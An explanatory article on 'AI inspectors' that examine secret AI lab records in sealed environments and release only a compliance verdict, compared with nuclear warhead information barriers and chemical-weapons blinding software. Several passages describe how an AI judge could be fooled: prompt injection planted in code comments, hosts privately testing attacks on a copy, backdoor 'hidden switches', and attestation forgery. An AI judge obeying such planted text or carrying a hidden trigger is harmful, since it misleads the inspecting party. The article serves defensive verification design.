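# AI inspectors that examine secret AI work and report only a compliance verdict

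## How an AI inspector could check secret work and report only a verdict

An AI inspector is a proposed tool for checking whether parties that do not trust each other are keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. An AI system examines one party's secret records inside a closed computing environment and releases only a short answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". If everything works, the other party learns nothing else. So far there are only a handful of policy proposals and some early prototypes.

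The problem an AI inspector would address is older than AI. A state that signs an arms agreement wants to see much of its rival's activity and show little of its own. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to such agreements, because monitoring has to make a state's arming visible enough to reassure the other side, but not so visible that the state becomes less secure.

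The best evidence of what an AI laboratory has been doing is its code, weights and training logs, but these are often also the secrets it wants to protect. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training log records the data, settings, computing used and intermediate results of a training run. A competitor could use it to repeat the training and learn from the laboratory's failed attempts.

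Self-reporting by states does not replace outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and hardly anyone would think it did between rivals. A state could instead open its files to foreign experts, but they would leave knowing what the files contain. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the central advantage of machine inspectors over human ones is that programmers can write code that retains and transmits nothing beyond what the task requires, while nobody can guarantee this of a person.

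"AI inspector" is shorthand for an arrangement with three roles. The host is the party whose secrets are inspected (the "prover" in many papers). The inspector is the party that wants to know whether the host complies (the "verifier"). The AI judge reads the host's records and gives the verdict, and it should belong to neither side.

### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose two states have agreed not to train AI systems to do AI research, and one of them is now the host.

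The two sides first agree on the wording of a question, such as "Did any training run at this site between January and June use tasks meant to teach a model to do AI research?" They also agree on the AI judge, its instructions and the permitted answers. They need an AI judge because the question is about what data is for. Ordinary software can add up computing hours, but it cannot tell whether ten thousand programming exercises amount to a course in AI research. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which describes a prototype auditor for software, identifies the same gap in existing cryptographic tools, which can prove a sum or show which program ran but cannot prove that a body of code does what its documentation promises. In *Auditor in a box*, an account of another working prototype, this stage ends with both parties signing a "plan" that specifies the inputs, every step of computation and the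 outputs.

Next they need a sealed environment, a computing space with physical and logical limits on what can go in and out. A cheap option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a commercial chip that hides the data inside it even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer a form of this. A TEE comes with remote attestation. The chip measures the program it has loaded and signs the result with a key that should never leave the chip. If anyone has altered the agreed program, the measurement changes and both sides can see it. The host can therefore check that the program contains no instruction to copy the host's files out, and the inspector can check that the agreed judge is running, rather than a substitute that always answers "compliant".

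Whether that is good enough depends on who might attack the chip. Harack thinks it is probably enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined United States or China. An attacker who extracts the signing key, for instance, can forge any attestation. For the most sensitive work, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out a stricter design, in which confidential data never leaves the host's facility, even in encrypted form, and the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

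The host then loads its records, and the inspector needs assurance that the host did not recently rewrite them. The usual safeguard is a commitment, which is a short fingerprint, or hash, that a standard mathematical function computes from a file. Changing a single character produces a very different fingerprint, and reconstructing a long file from its fingerprint is not practical. If the host has handed over fingerprints of its training logs every week since January, the software in the sealed environment can recompute them in July from the logs the host has loaded. Any file that changed after its fingerprint was due will not match.

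The AI inspector works through the files, following references from one to the next, and may ask for any that seem to be missing. Its working notes can quote the secrets freely because the notes stay inside the secure environment.

A small fixed program sits between the judge and the outside world and passes on only answers from the agreed list. The prototype in *Auditor in a box* can limit the output to one bit per run, whatever the judge writes. By comparison, the Meta model that Scher and Thiergart (2024) use as an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has 405 billion weights at 16 bits each, or about 6.5 trillion bits. Stealing a model that size through one-bit verdicts would be impractical, but a single well-chosen bit can still reveal something valuable.

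A verdict of "not compliant" may be wrong, so the parties also need a way to appeal. *Auditor in a box* argues that if the accusation is false, evidence that clears the host must exist somewhere. The host gets a fixed period to put that evidence into the box, where the judge considers it under instructions that both sides have signed. The paper argues that this makes it acceptable to set the judge to be suspicious. That seems right when the missing context is in a document, but an appeal helps less when the innocent explanation is something that an engineer knew and never wrote down.

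Finally, the host's records, the judge's notes and whatever remains in the machine's memory must be erased, because a sealed environment that keeps its contents is still worth breaking into. Another version of the MIRI paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, lists memory wiping among its defences for this reason, along with keeping the equipment off any outside network.

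### What has to hold

The verdict is worth something to both sides only if four things are true at once:

- The question captures the rule.
- The records are real and complete.
- The judge is right.
- Nothing but the verdict gets out.

These failures harm different parties. A leak harms the host, while a poorly defined question or false records harm the inspector, who is told that a violator is compliant (a missed violation). A judge's error can harm either party, because the judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm against a compliant host.

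A host that knows exactly what the inspector will look for can arrange its work to pass. In the imagined case, it might file its AI research exercises under general software engineering. Harack compares this to teaching to the test and concludes that the inspector may need to keep some of its tests secret. But then the host has to let instructions it has never seen run on its most valuable files. An example plan in *Auditor in a box* partly solves this problem. Before a secret query runs, a step inside the box checks it against a published policy on which queries are allowed, and blocks it if it breaks the policy. The host doesn't need to see the query, but it does have to trust the check.

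Commitments cannot prove that records are true, because a matching fingerprint shows only that a log has not changed since the host handed the fingerprint over. One commenter on *Auditor in a box* objects to letting the parties submit data at all, since tampering is so easy, and would connect the box directly to the data centre so that it can collect data itself. Even this covers only known sites, and some AI research needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The prototype's developers face a similar problem on a smaller scale, because checking one data pipeline cannot show that the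 laboratory is not running a second one elsewhere. They propose periodic visits by a human auditor with access to the whole system. That is sensible for a company and a domestic auditor, but between rival states it brings back the foreign expert whom the sealed box was meant to replace.

Scher asks that the judge be good at the work, hard to manipulate and not trying to sabotage the inspection. The obvious way to manipulate it is prompt injection, which means planting text in the inspected material to sway the judge. A code comment, for example, might tell it that a treaty body has already cleared the file. Both sides will want to examine the judge before they accept it, but this makes injection harder to prevent, because a host with its own copy can test attacks in private until one works. *Auditor in a box* proposes to detect injections and punish them, for example with a lawsuit, but states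 would need some other penalty.

A deeper drawback of using an AI judge to answer semantic questions is that the parties can no longer prove the checking program correct. Harack notes that when the program is ordinary code, both parties can inspect it down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose. With an AI judge, they can still confirm byte for byte which weights ran, but they can't tell from those weights what it will conclude about a file it has never seen, so they have to rely on testing.

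TEEs have a history of side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect signs such as timing. A more ordinary risk of leaks comes from governments wanting reasons for a verdict. A government told that a host is "not compliant" will want to know what the violation was before it does anything drastic, and each added detail reveals something about the host. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer might output findings such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm", which would help an enforcer but also give competitors new information. The appeals procedure in *Auditor in a box* has a public ledger, meant to expose hosts who appeal repeatedly in search of a version that passes. The ledger briefly describes what each successful appeal changed, which a strict verdict-only system could not allow.

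### Who has proposed it

Scher and Thiergart described the idea for use in treaties in November 2024. AI systems would work for long stretches on sensitive data and release only a non-sensitive result. Their example was an "Evaluation Bot" that tests another country's models. They rated the feasibility as medium, estimated that development would take one to four years, and warned that the systems would have to become much harder to manipulate. In spring 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed AI-assisted inspections between rival states, with AI verifiers examining the sensitive material and reporting a simple verdict on compliance. Google researchers have made a related proposal to use a language model as a trusted third party.

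Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest short sketch in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and specify its questions. The auditor reviews all of one side's data and reports to both, and the data then disappears from its servers. The report contains more than a verdict, since it includes the auditor's conclusions and an assessment of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort the result. That assessment would help an inspector judge whether the records are real. Forethought considers the scheme technologically difficult because useful versions would need to be very reliable, and it suggests starting with legal and financial audits. One of its suggested first projects is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit.

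Harack's article describes a related method more than it supports these proposals. The method runs agreed code on private data, with no AI judge. In a trial, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that they could inspect a program together and then run it on data that each kept from the others. The trial supports the claim that sealed computation works among cooperative parties, but it did not test an AI's judgment or a host that was trying to cheat.

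AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspections need not protect secrets. Under its plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and logs. "Trusted external AIs" could help them search, but the AIs would pass suspicious items to people, who would see everything relevant. The article defends this openness on the grounds that the secrets are leaking anyway, because staff change employers, hackers get in, and states can bribe or coerce insiders.

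That may well be true of commercial know-how today, but it is less convincing for security. The same article names poisoned training data and cyberattacks on chips as ways for one state to slow another's AI programme if inspections fail, and inspectors who had spent a year reading the other side's code would know which weaknesses to target. AI Frontiers also cites the nuclear precedent, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build one. Where inspectors needed to confirm what was inside a warhead, designers turned to instruments that showed only a pass or fail light.

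## Nuclear warhead inspections that showed only a pass or fail light

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and each isotope (variant of an element) does so at characteristic energies. An instrument near a warhead can count the rays at each energy to produce a gamma-ray spectrum, which shows which radioactive materials are inside. This would be very useful to an inspector, but also to a weapons designer. British scientists measured their own country's warheads in the early 2000s. They found that radiation data could in some cases reveal the mass of the fissile material and part of its arrangement, and that an outsider might be able to work out the design (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, 2010).

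An information barrier keeps the spectrum inside a machine. The detector and its electronics sit behind shielding, a program compares the measurement with a standard both sides have agreed on, and a light or short message gives the result. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos National Laboratory point out that a barrier that is good at protecting the host's secrets is just as good at hiding anything that would confirm the host's declaration. The standard therefore matters a lot. It can be a set of thresholds, called attributes, or a stored measurement of a genuine warhead, called a template.

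### Checking for plutonium above an agreed mass

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an attribute system from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to monitor surplus weapons material without learning anything about the weapons. According to Cliff and colleagues, their experts reviewed every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they chose three tests that a machine could run in private.

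The machine first checks for gamma rays at energies characteristic of plutonium. It then uses the same spectrum to measure the ratio of two isotopes. The item passes this check if it contains at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, a mix typical of weapons and not of spent reactor fuel. Finally, the machine checks that the mass of plutonium exceeds a minimum that the parties set for each facility. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, so the machine estimates the amount of plutonium-240 by counting neutrons, then uses the isotope ratio to calculate the total.

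The three parties decided not to check whether an item was really a warhead or part of one, because they thought trying to do so would put too many secrets at risk. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would therefore pass if it was heavy enough. They also did no particular work on uranium.

The mass test is also imprecise. Seager (2007), of Sandia National Laboratories, describes a portable American attribute system in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*. TRADS used a single gamma-ray detector to calculate a minimum mass, and Seager warns that the threshold might have to be set considerably below the true mass. Dense metal absorbs much of its own radiation, so the detector mainly picks up radiation from the outer layer. In a hypothetical case where a part contains four kilograms of plutonium and the threshold is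 two, a host could remove nearly half the plutonium and still get a green light.

### Matching a warhead against a stored reference

A template system checks whether an item resembles one that both sides already accept as genuine. The best-known example is Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) described in a paper of that name.

The host first presents a reference warhead or component. TRIS measures the background radiation and calibrates itself against welding rods that contain thorium, which emits gamma rays at known energies. It then measures the item, sorts the counts into broad energy groups and subtracts the background to produce the template. The 2001 paper gives 17 groups, while Seager's later table lists 16. Seager's table excludes two of those from the comparison, one because a slight calibration error would distort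 it and the other because its main source varies from one piece of plutonium to the next.

TRIS signs the template digitally so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the machine combines the two numbers into the signing key. Neither side can work out the key from its own number alone, and the key disappears when the power goes off.

When the host presents another item, TRIS checks the signature, measures the item and compares the result with the template. For each energy group, it squares the difference between the new count and the template and divides by the variance, a measure of how much the two should differ by chance and through ordinary variation between items. It then, in effect, averages the results to get the reduced chi-square. The item passes if this is below 4, which means that a typical group is off by less than about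 twice its expected uncertainty. Seager allows 1 per cent for variation in the group containing the main uranium-235 signal but 20 per cent in one containing americium-241, because the amount of americium in plutonium varies.

TRIS uses two identical computers in one case to keep the spectrum from reaching the display. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, the "black" one runs the keypad and screen, and a steel plate separates them. While TRIS is handling secrets, only whole-number codes can pass between the computers, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. The black computer looks up the code and displays a message written in advance. The small program between an AI judge and the outside world would do much the same job.

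Sorting a spectrum into 16 groups discards most of its detail, but the template is still secret. Hamel (2019), also of Sandia, notes in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any system that captures a spectrum carries some risk of losing it, even behind a barrier.

If the host passes off a fake as the reference warhead used to make the template, every matching fake will pass after it. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest that the inspector could choose the reference warhead, perhaps straight from a ballistic missile. It would be expensive for a state to keep fakes on its deployed missiles in case an inspector chose one, so this seems a good solution where missiles are available.

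Even with a genuine reference, a host might remove some of the fissile material from a later warhead, or build a decoy that gives off the right radiation. Norwegian reviewers of the British research raised both possibilities. Glaser and Göttsche (2016) explain in *Low-resolution Gamma-ray Spectrometry for an Information Barrier Based on the Template-Matching Approach* that the measurement is mostly sensitive to isotopes near the surface, so changes deeper inside may not show. Göttsche, Schirm and Glaser therefore add further checks in a follow-up, including one on the total count rate. Glaser and colleagues caution that fooling such a detector is harder than it may appear. They would use template matching as a first layer and take more demanding measurements of some items chosen at random.

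### What the projects built and showed

In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) of Brookhaven National Laboratory set out the idea of a warhead inspection system that shows only a pass or fail light. The laboratory built a prototype in the early 1990s. CIVET consisted of a gamma-ray detector and a computer that could do only this job. American teams used it on warheads and warhead components in several government exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999).

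Sandia's template method started as a domestic tool. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States takes warheads apart, had used it since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers, with no need to hide the data. In 1997 Sandia demonstrated an arms control version at Pantex and Los Alamos. It matched templates and displayed nothing classified, but it ran on a laptop that no foreign inspector could have checked properly. Sandia built TRIS to solve that problem and is still revising it. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version.

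The Trilateral Initiative also produced and demonstrated a prototype. After nearly 200 meetings, its working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from inspecting plutonium in this way. That seems too generous because, as Cliff and colleagues point out, the parties had not settled how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen if an item failed. The project ended for political reasons before they resolved these questions. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls, and Russia's representative never got permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement. By September 2002, the Bush and Putin administrations had decided to end the project.

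Britain and Norway began working together in 2007, in what became the UK-Norway Initiative. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it learn how to make them, so a leak would have broken the law as well as compromised a secret. The two countries agreed on a design and each built a prototype. The device showed a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail, then deleted its data. It was much less ambitious than its predecessors, because it checked only whether a radioactive material was present, and the material was cobalt-60 inside a mock weapon. The project tested whether a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could design such a machine together, and they succeeded. It provided little evidence about whether the machine would detect cheating with a real warhead.

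The treaties in force over this period did not require any of these devices. Hays (2019) notes in *MIT scientists build bomb test to ensure nuclear disarmament compliance* that the United States and Russia had been disarming missiles and bombers rather than destroying warheads under inspection. Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no information barrier had yet been authenticated, meaning that no inspecting side had satisfied itself that its results were genuine. They knew of one case in which the United States cleared a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, who saw the result but could not check the machine.

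### Whoever handles the equipment last

Designers distinguish certification, which assures the host that the equipment cannot reveal secrets, from authentication, which assures the inspector that the displayed result is a true report on the real item.

It is fairly easy to satisfy either the host or the inspectors alone. The host can be confident that its secrets are safe if it builds the machine and lets nobody else near it. Inspectors can be confident in the result if they bring their own machine, as they did with radiation detectors under two earlier treaties, on intermediate-range and strategic missiles.

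Both sides need assurance about the same machine. If the inspector builds it, the host cannot allow it near a warhead until the host's engineers have examined it in private, because it might contain a hidden transmitter or memory. But after that examination, the inspector no longer knows what is in the machine. If the inspector then takes it away for another look, the host no longer knows either. MacArthur and colleagues sum this up by saying that both parties will insist on the last private inspection, and whatever the order, only one of them can have it.

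The inspector also cannot check the machine after it has measured a warhead, because it may contain traces of the secret data and the host will not let it leave. For this reason, Tolk (2007), in the Sandia presentation *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, rules out taking equipment away for laboratory examination after a sensitive measurement.

Tolk warns that testing equipment beforehand will not find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes it work correctly in tests and give altered results in real use. A backdoor in an AI judge would pose the same problem. In *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (2001), Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, an American and Russian team, give the example of a radioactive label on the inspected object that could trigger a false result. A surprise test might catch some switches, but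 the test objects would be several kilograms of weapons material in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues doubt that anyone could put one in the machine without the host knowing which object it was.

When the two needs conflict, the host's usually comes first. Seager and colleagues consider protecting classified information more important and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues think the imbalance is smaller than it looks, because the roles reverse at the next inspection and either side can veto a design. But vetoing a design means having no inspection. The coming role reversal might discourage a host from being obstructive, but it seems unlikely to deter a state that is secretly keeping warheads. Their paper assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement and does not address a party that isn't, though inspections are meant to detect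 such a party.

### Joint designs, random choice and old chips

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets each side inspect different machines in private. The two sides design the equipment together, and the host examines and approves several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy to use on the warhead and at least one more to take home and dismantle. Both sides seal the rest and store them as spares. The host has checked every machine that might come near its warhead, but it can't know in advance which ones the inspector will take apart.

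Suppose there are ten copies, the inspector dismantles one, and its laboratory always recognises a rigged machine. A host that rigs all ten is certain to be caught. Its best plan is to rig five. It then has about a 28 per cent chance that the inspection uses a rigged copy and the laboratory gets a clean one, and a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host's best chance of success falls to about 13 per cent. That would be a poor gamble for most governments, but these figures hold only if the laboratory can find the switch.

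Random selection among multiple copies also depends on nobody touching the chosen machine before the measurement. The machine stays in the host's building during that time, so an inspector relies on seals and tamper-proof cases. The Trilateral Initiative's experts thought that multiple copies were the most workable option, partly because a state might need 18 months to review equipment built by the IAEA, but the project closed before anyone settled the matter. A decade later, MacArthur and colleagues wrote that the practicalities of random selection were still poorly understood. They also said that an earlier project called AVNG had only partly demonstrated joint design. The British and Norwegian prototypes went further, but the two countries were friendly and did not use a real warhead.

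TRIS attempts the harder task of letting an inspector trust a machine that the host supplied. The inspector can scan the welds on its steel case in about ten minutes. The metal crystallises in a random pattern that identifies the case, and the scan also shows holes that were repaired too well to see. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the machine uses it to compute a fingerprint of its programs, which must match the fingerprint from a trusted identical machine. This is a forerunner of the remote attestation in modern chips. Because the machine under suspicion does the computing, an altered one might pass by keeping a clean copy of its programs and computing the fingerprint from that. The first version also had more basic gaps. Sandia's *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* acknowledges that one component handling the secret spectrum sat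 outside the protected case, and that the software check did not cover one of the chips inside.

CIVET divided control of the machine between the host and the inspector. The agreed program sat on one memory card, the host controlled a second card with the template, and the inspector supplied a third with codes for checking the program. The computer compared each instruction with the inspector's codes before running it and stopped if they did not match. Neither side could secretly substitute its own software, but both still had to trust the circuits that made the comparison. The Russian specialists who studied the design in 2001 identified the computer unit as a possible weak point because it might contain undocumented circuits. They also worried about memory chips made to look like ordinary capacitors.

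The remaining option is to make the machine so simple that there is little room to hide anything. CIVET had no operating system, and its processor came with a complete specification, down to the layout of the metal on the chip. Glaser and colleagues went further and used a 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The chip is simple, and its makers had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

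They also replaced the electronic template with a punched card. The machine computes a fingerprint of the card, so the inspector can confirm that the host brings the same one each time. The card contains extra digits chosen by the host, which stop the inspector from recovering the template by trying likely values until the fingerprint matches. The host can choose to reveal a little more by covering the card with a mask whose holes expose selected numbers, such as the one for the energy group dominated by the calibration source, whose strength both sides know. The system measured a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium 100 times, and it passed every time. This is encouraging evidence that false alarms are rare, but the trial did not include a decoy, so it did not measure how often the system would miss one.

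Some physicists propose comparing warheads without a computer, using a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. But Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, points out that the inspector must still establish that a relevant measurement took place.

AI inspections would be hard to keep this simple. A 1970s processor can compare a dozen numbers but cannot run a model that reads source code. It could still run the small program that limits an AI judge's output to one bit. Old chips could therefore help a host certify that only the verdict gets out, but they would do very little to help an inspector authenticate the judge that produced it.

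### How chemical weapons inspectors limit what they see

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already use a filter of this kind when they check commercial factories for banned chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Their main instrument separates a sample into its components and records a kind of fingerprint for each one. Anyone who studied the full record could also learn about the factory's other chemicals, including its trade secrets.

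The commission that prepared the inspectorate's work therefore required instruments to record relevant chemicals and suppress everything else, according to *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis*, a conference paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In 1995, Steve Stein of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing a program for this, which compares each component with a library of chemical agents and their ingredients and reports only the matches. NIST says possible leaks of business information were a critical issue for the United States and many other countries, and that the OPCW formally accepted the program after the treaty took effect in 1997.

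The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies facing inspection, describes "blinding" software that counts a chemical as identified when the match exceeds 80 per cent and shows only the targeted compound in the final result. By July 2014 the OPCW had carried out 68 sampling missions at plants that handle one class of controlled chemicals, according to Forman and Gregg (2014) in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*. They list a restricted mode among the instrument's features, but their total does not show how many missions used it.

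According to a poster from the OPCW's laboratory, restricted mode may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample, and the library, which then covered about 5,000 compounds, might not include the chemical a plant was making.

Chemical inspectors have an easier problem than nuclear inspectors. They can bring their own instrument, and they run a known test mixture through it before and after the day's samples. They also split each sample into eight portions and keep some in reserve for outside laboratories to analyse if a result is unclear, although American law forbids sending samples from American plants abroad. Warhead inspectors have no spare sample to send out, so they have to rely on the light.

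## Which rules in draft AI treaties can be put as yes-or-no questions

Warhead inspectors could rely on a pass-or-fail light because negotiators had already turned each rule into something a machine can measure, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The rules in proposed AI agreements are more varied, since some are already numerical while others depend on the purpose of the research.

In 2025, MIRI published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and could use only approved methods, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.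 The coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses.

Naci Cankaya of MIRI gives a looser set of example rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. States would keep their models' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers) readable, instead of letting models reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. They would also lodge a fingerprint of every checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) with an independent body. They would run only approved models, even internally, and ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

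A third proposal came from OpenAI in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers measure their progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and use it when setting shared limits. Eight days later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

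### Sorting the rules

Some of these rules can be checked with only arithmetic on records. If the two sides can agree on a short program that computes the answer for a rule, they don't need an AI judge for it.

Other rules are semantic but bounded. A short program couldn't check compliance with them, but competent engineers from both states, given the same complete files, would nearly always agree on the answer, because it depends only on what the code does.

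A rule is open-ended if those engineers could read everything and still disagree. This usually happens when the answer depends on what somebody intended or what the work might lead to.

The parties could test whether a rule can be put as a yes-or-no question by writing a hundred imaginary case files, giving them to specialists from both countries and counting the files on which they disagree. If the specialists disagreed on twenty, a better AI inspector would not help with those twenty, because they have no agreed answer.

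| Rule | Proposed by | Question for the judge | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | Does any run's total exceed the limit? | Arithmetic |
| Report every checkpoint | Cankaya | Does each saved model match a lodged fingerprint? | Arithmetic |
| Run only approved models | Cankaya | Is the fingerprint of each running model on the list? | Arithmetic |
| Stay within a perplexity limit | Pachocki | Is any model's score beyond the limit? | Arithmetic |
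| Use only approved training methods | Scher and colleagues | Does the training code do anything that is not on the list? | Bounded |
| No neuralese | Cankaya | Does the model carry its reasoning forward in anything but text? | Bounded |
| Chains of thought reflect the model's real goals | Cankaya | Did the model's written reasoning match what it was trying to do? | Open-ended |
| No banned uses | Cankaya | Did anyone use a model for a covert influence campaign? | Open-ended |
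| No research towards superintelligence | Scher and colleagues | Did any project aim at a forbidden capability? | Open-ended |

The rule on readable reasoning appears twice because it contains two requirements. Engineers can tell from a model's design whether it reasons in text, but whether that text accurately reflects the model's goals is a research problem that nobody can settle by reading the files.

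Banned uses are difficult for another reason. A request alone may not show whether the use is banned. People running an influence campaign and people running an advertising campaign may ask a model for the same paragraphs, and the campaigns differ in who is paying and whether readers know. Cankaya's list would also forbid helping unapproved users with work related to biological or nuclear weapons, so the same request could be legal from one laboratory and illegal from another. Cankaya considers the covert use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect.

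### Counting operations

For the limit on training, the question might be: "Between 1 January and 30 June, did the declared sites carry out any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations?"

The training log and the record of chip use give two separate estimates of the number of operations used in training. For a standard language model, the first estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on two trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁴. The second estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. If an H100 chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 320 of them would take three months to reach the limit. A large difference between the estimates would suggest that something is missing from the records.

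If the host trains a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, saves it, and starts a second run from the saved weights with another 9 × 10²³, each run is legal, but the resulting model has had nearly twice the permitted training. Counting all the operations that went into the starting weights would close this loophole, but it would also prohibit minor changes to some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so a hospital that spent an afternoon adapting it to its medical notes would break the treaty. Negotiators would have to choose one of these two definitions of a run or write an exception for older models.

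Fingerprinting a model's weights raises a similar problem. Rounding the weights so that the model needs less computing power changes the fingerprint, so an approved model would look unapproved after a harmless change. A host could also add software that lets the model do much more without changing the fingerprint. Cankaya would therefore require states to report that software too.

Even a perfect count of training operations may be a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train them. Anthropic had earlier supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California.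 Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, which leaves some margin. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. This is why their draft restricts research as well as training. The training limit is the easiest rule to check, but it will stay useful only if states also obey the research restrictions, which are the hardest to check.

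### Limiting perplexity

To measure perplexity, testers show a model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, or loss. A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

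Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit and not go below it until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The question could be, "Does every base model the host has trained score at least 0.70 on the agreed test?" A base model is one that has finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

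A sealed environment would suit this test well. As Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI measured its published scores on text from its own codebase. It would be unlikely to give that text to a rival. In a sealed environment, both sides could use a text that the host had never seen and so could not prepare for.

Treaty drafters would first have to agree on the unit for measuring a model's loss, or prediction error. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.90 and passes. If the other uses 1,300, it scores 0.69 and fails.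 Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

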